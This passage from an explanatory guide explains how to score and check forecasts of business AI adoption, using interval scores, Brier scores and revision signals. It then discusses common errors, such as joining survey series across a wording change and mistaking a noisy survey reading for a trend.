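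The simplest score for ranges is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. Out of many 80% ranges, about 80% should contain the outcome. Seven size classes in one survey round are not seven independent tests, because better AI products or a recession would move them all in the same direction. Forecasts for several dates give more information.

Coverage alone favors ranges that are too wide, since a range from 0% to 100% always contains the outcome. The interval score corrects this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for missing, and lower scores are better. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If the rate in 2029 is 72%, the range from 29% to 68% scores 39 + 10 × 4 = 79. A range from 10% to 90% contains the outcome but scores slightly worse, at 80.

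Forecasters usually score yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The nine cases above give a probability of 75% that at least 40% of firms with 5 to 9 employees will use AI in 2029. If that happens, the score is (0.75 − 1)² = 0.06, and if it doesn't, the score is 0.56. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster needs the average over many questions, because a single good score may be luck.

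Nobody has to wait until 2029 to learn something. The nine cases give a range of 26% to 36% for the autumn of 2027. By then the same-speed and half-speed assumptions will differ by five points, which six surveys can easily detect, while the 50% and 100% ceilings, fitted to the same growth, will differ by only one. Several developments would justify revising the forecast earlier or by more:

- A full six-survey average falls outside the range for its date, and the next one confirms it.
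- The share of firms that expect to use AI within six months starts to rise clearly faster or more slowly, as it did before actual use sped up in early 2025.
- Growth slows sharply among firms with 250 or more employees. They are furthest along, so a ceiling should show up there first.
- A new AI supplement finds that many more or many fewer firms consider AI not applicable to their business.

### Common errors

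The most serious mistake is to join survey series across a change in question wording. About 10% of firms used AI under the old BTOS question in the autumn of 2025, and 24.6% did under the new one a year later. Treating these as one series gives a speed of about 1.1 a year, more than twice the real one, and a national forecast of about 90% in three years instead of 59%.

A forecast for firms goes wrong if it starts from the share of workers who use AI. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Applying a speed of 0.50 to that share for three years gives 76%, instead of the 55% forecast for firms with 5 to 9 employees.

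Consumer curves have a similar problem. By November 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, about half of the people in the survey of workers and households that Allen uses had tried generative AI outside work, while 18% of firms used AI. A person can start using a chatbot without permission or a business reason. A forecast that assumed firms would follow consumers would have been more than 30 percentage points too high.

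Forecasts can also go wrong by treating one company's customers as representative of the whole economy. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fitted an S-curve to payments by Ramp's customers, reweighted by industry, and projected that about 80% of businesses would be paying for AI by 2028. The BTOS rate would need a speed of 1.1 to reach 80% by the end of 2028. Reweighting by industry does not correct the estimate if Ramp's customers adopt AI earlier than other firms in their industries, a possibility Epoch AI raises.

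Finally, one or two odd readings can look like a turning point. In health care, the share of businesses using AI fell from 21.6% to 18.6% between two surveys in early 2026, which could have been mistaken for the start of a decline, but it was 21.8% in the next survey.

Apollo's September 2025 chart showed AI use among the largest firms falling by two points. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, wrote that the data were "starting to show a slowdown in AI adoption for large companies". *‘Human skills’ are at a premium again* (Lichtenberg, 2025) presented the fall as a reversal after two years of experiments, while ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* called it small and perhaps temporary.

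The chart already used six-survey averages, so a single noisy survey did not cause the fall. If such an average falls two points when three of its six surveys are replaced, the new three must average four points less than the old three. With about 440 large firms answering each survey, sampling error would rarely produce a gap that large. The more likely cause is the bureau's change of sample in July 2025, just as the line turned down. Extending the fall as a trend would have forecast about 3% use among large firms a year later. Instead, their use, as measured by the new question, grew by about ten points between February and October 2026.
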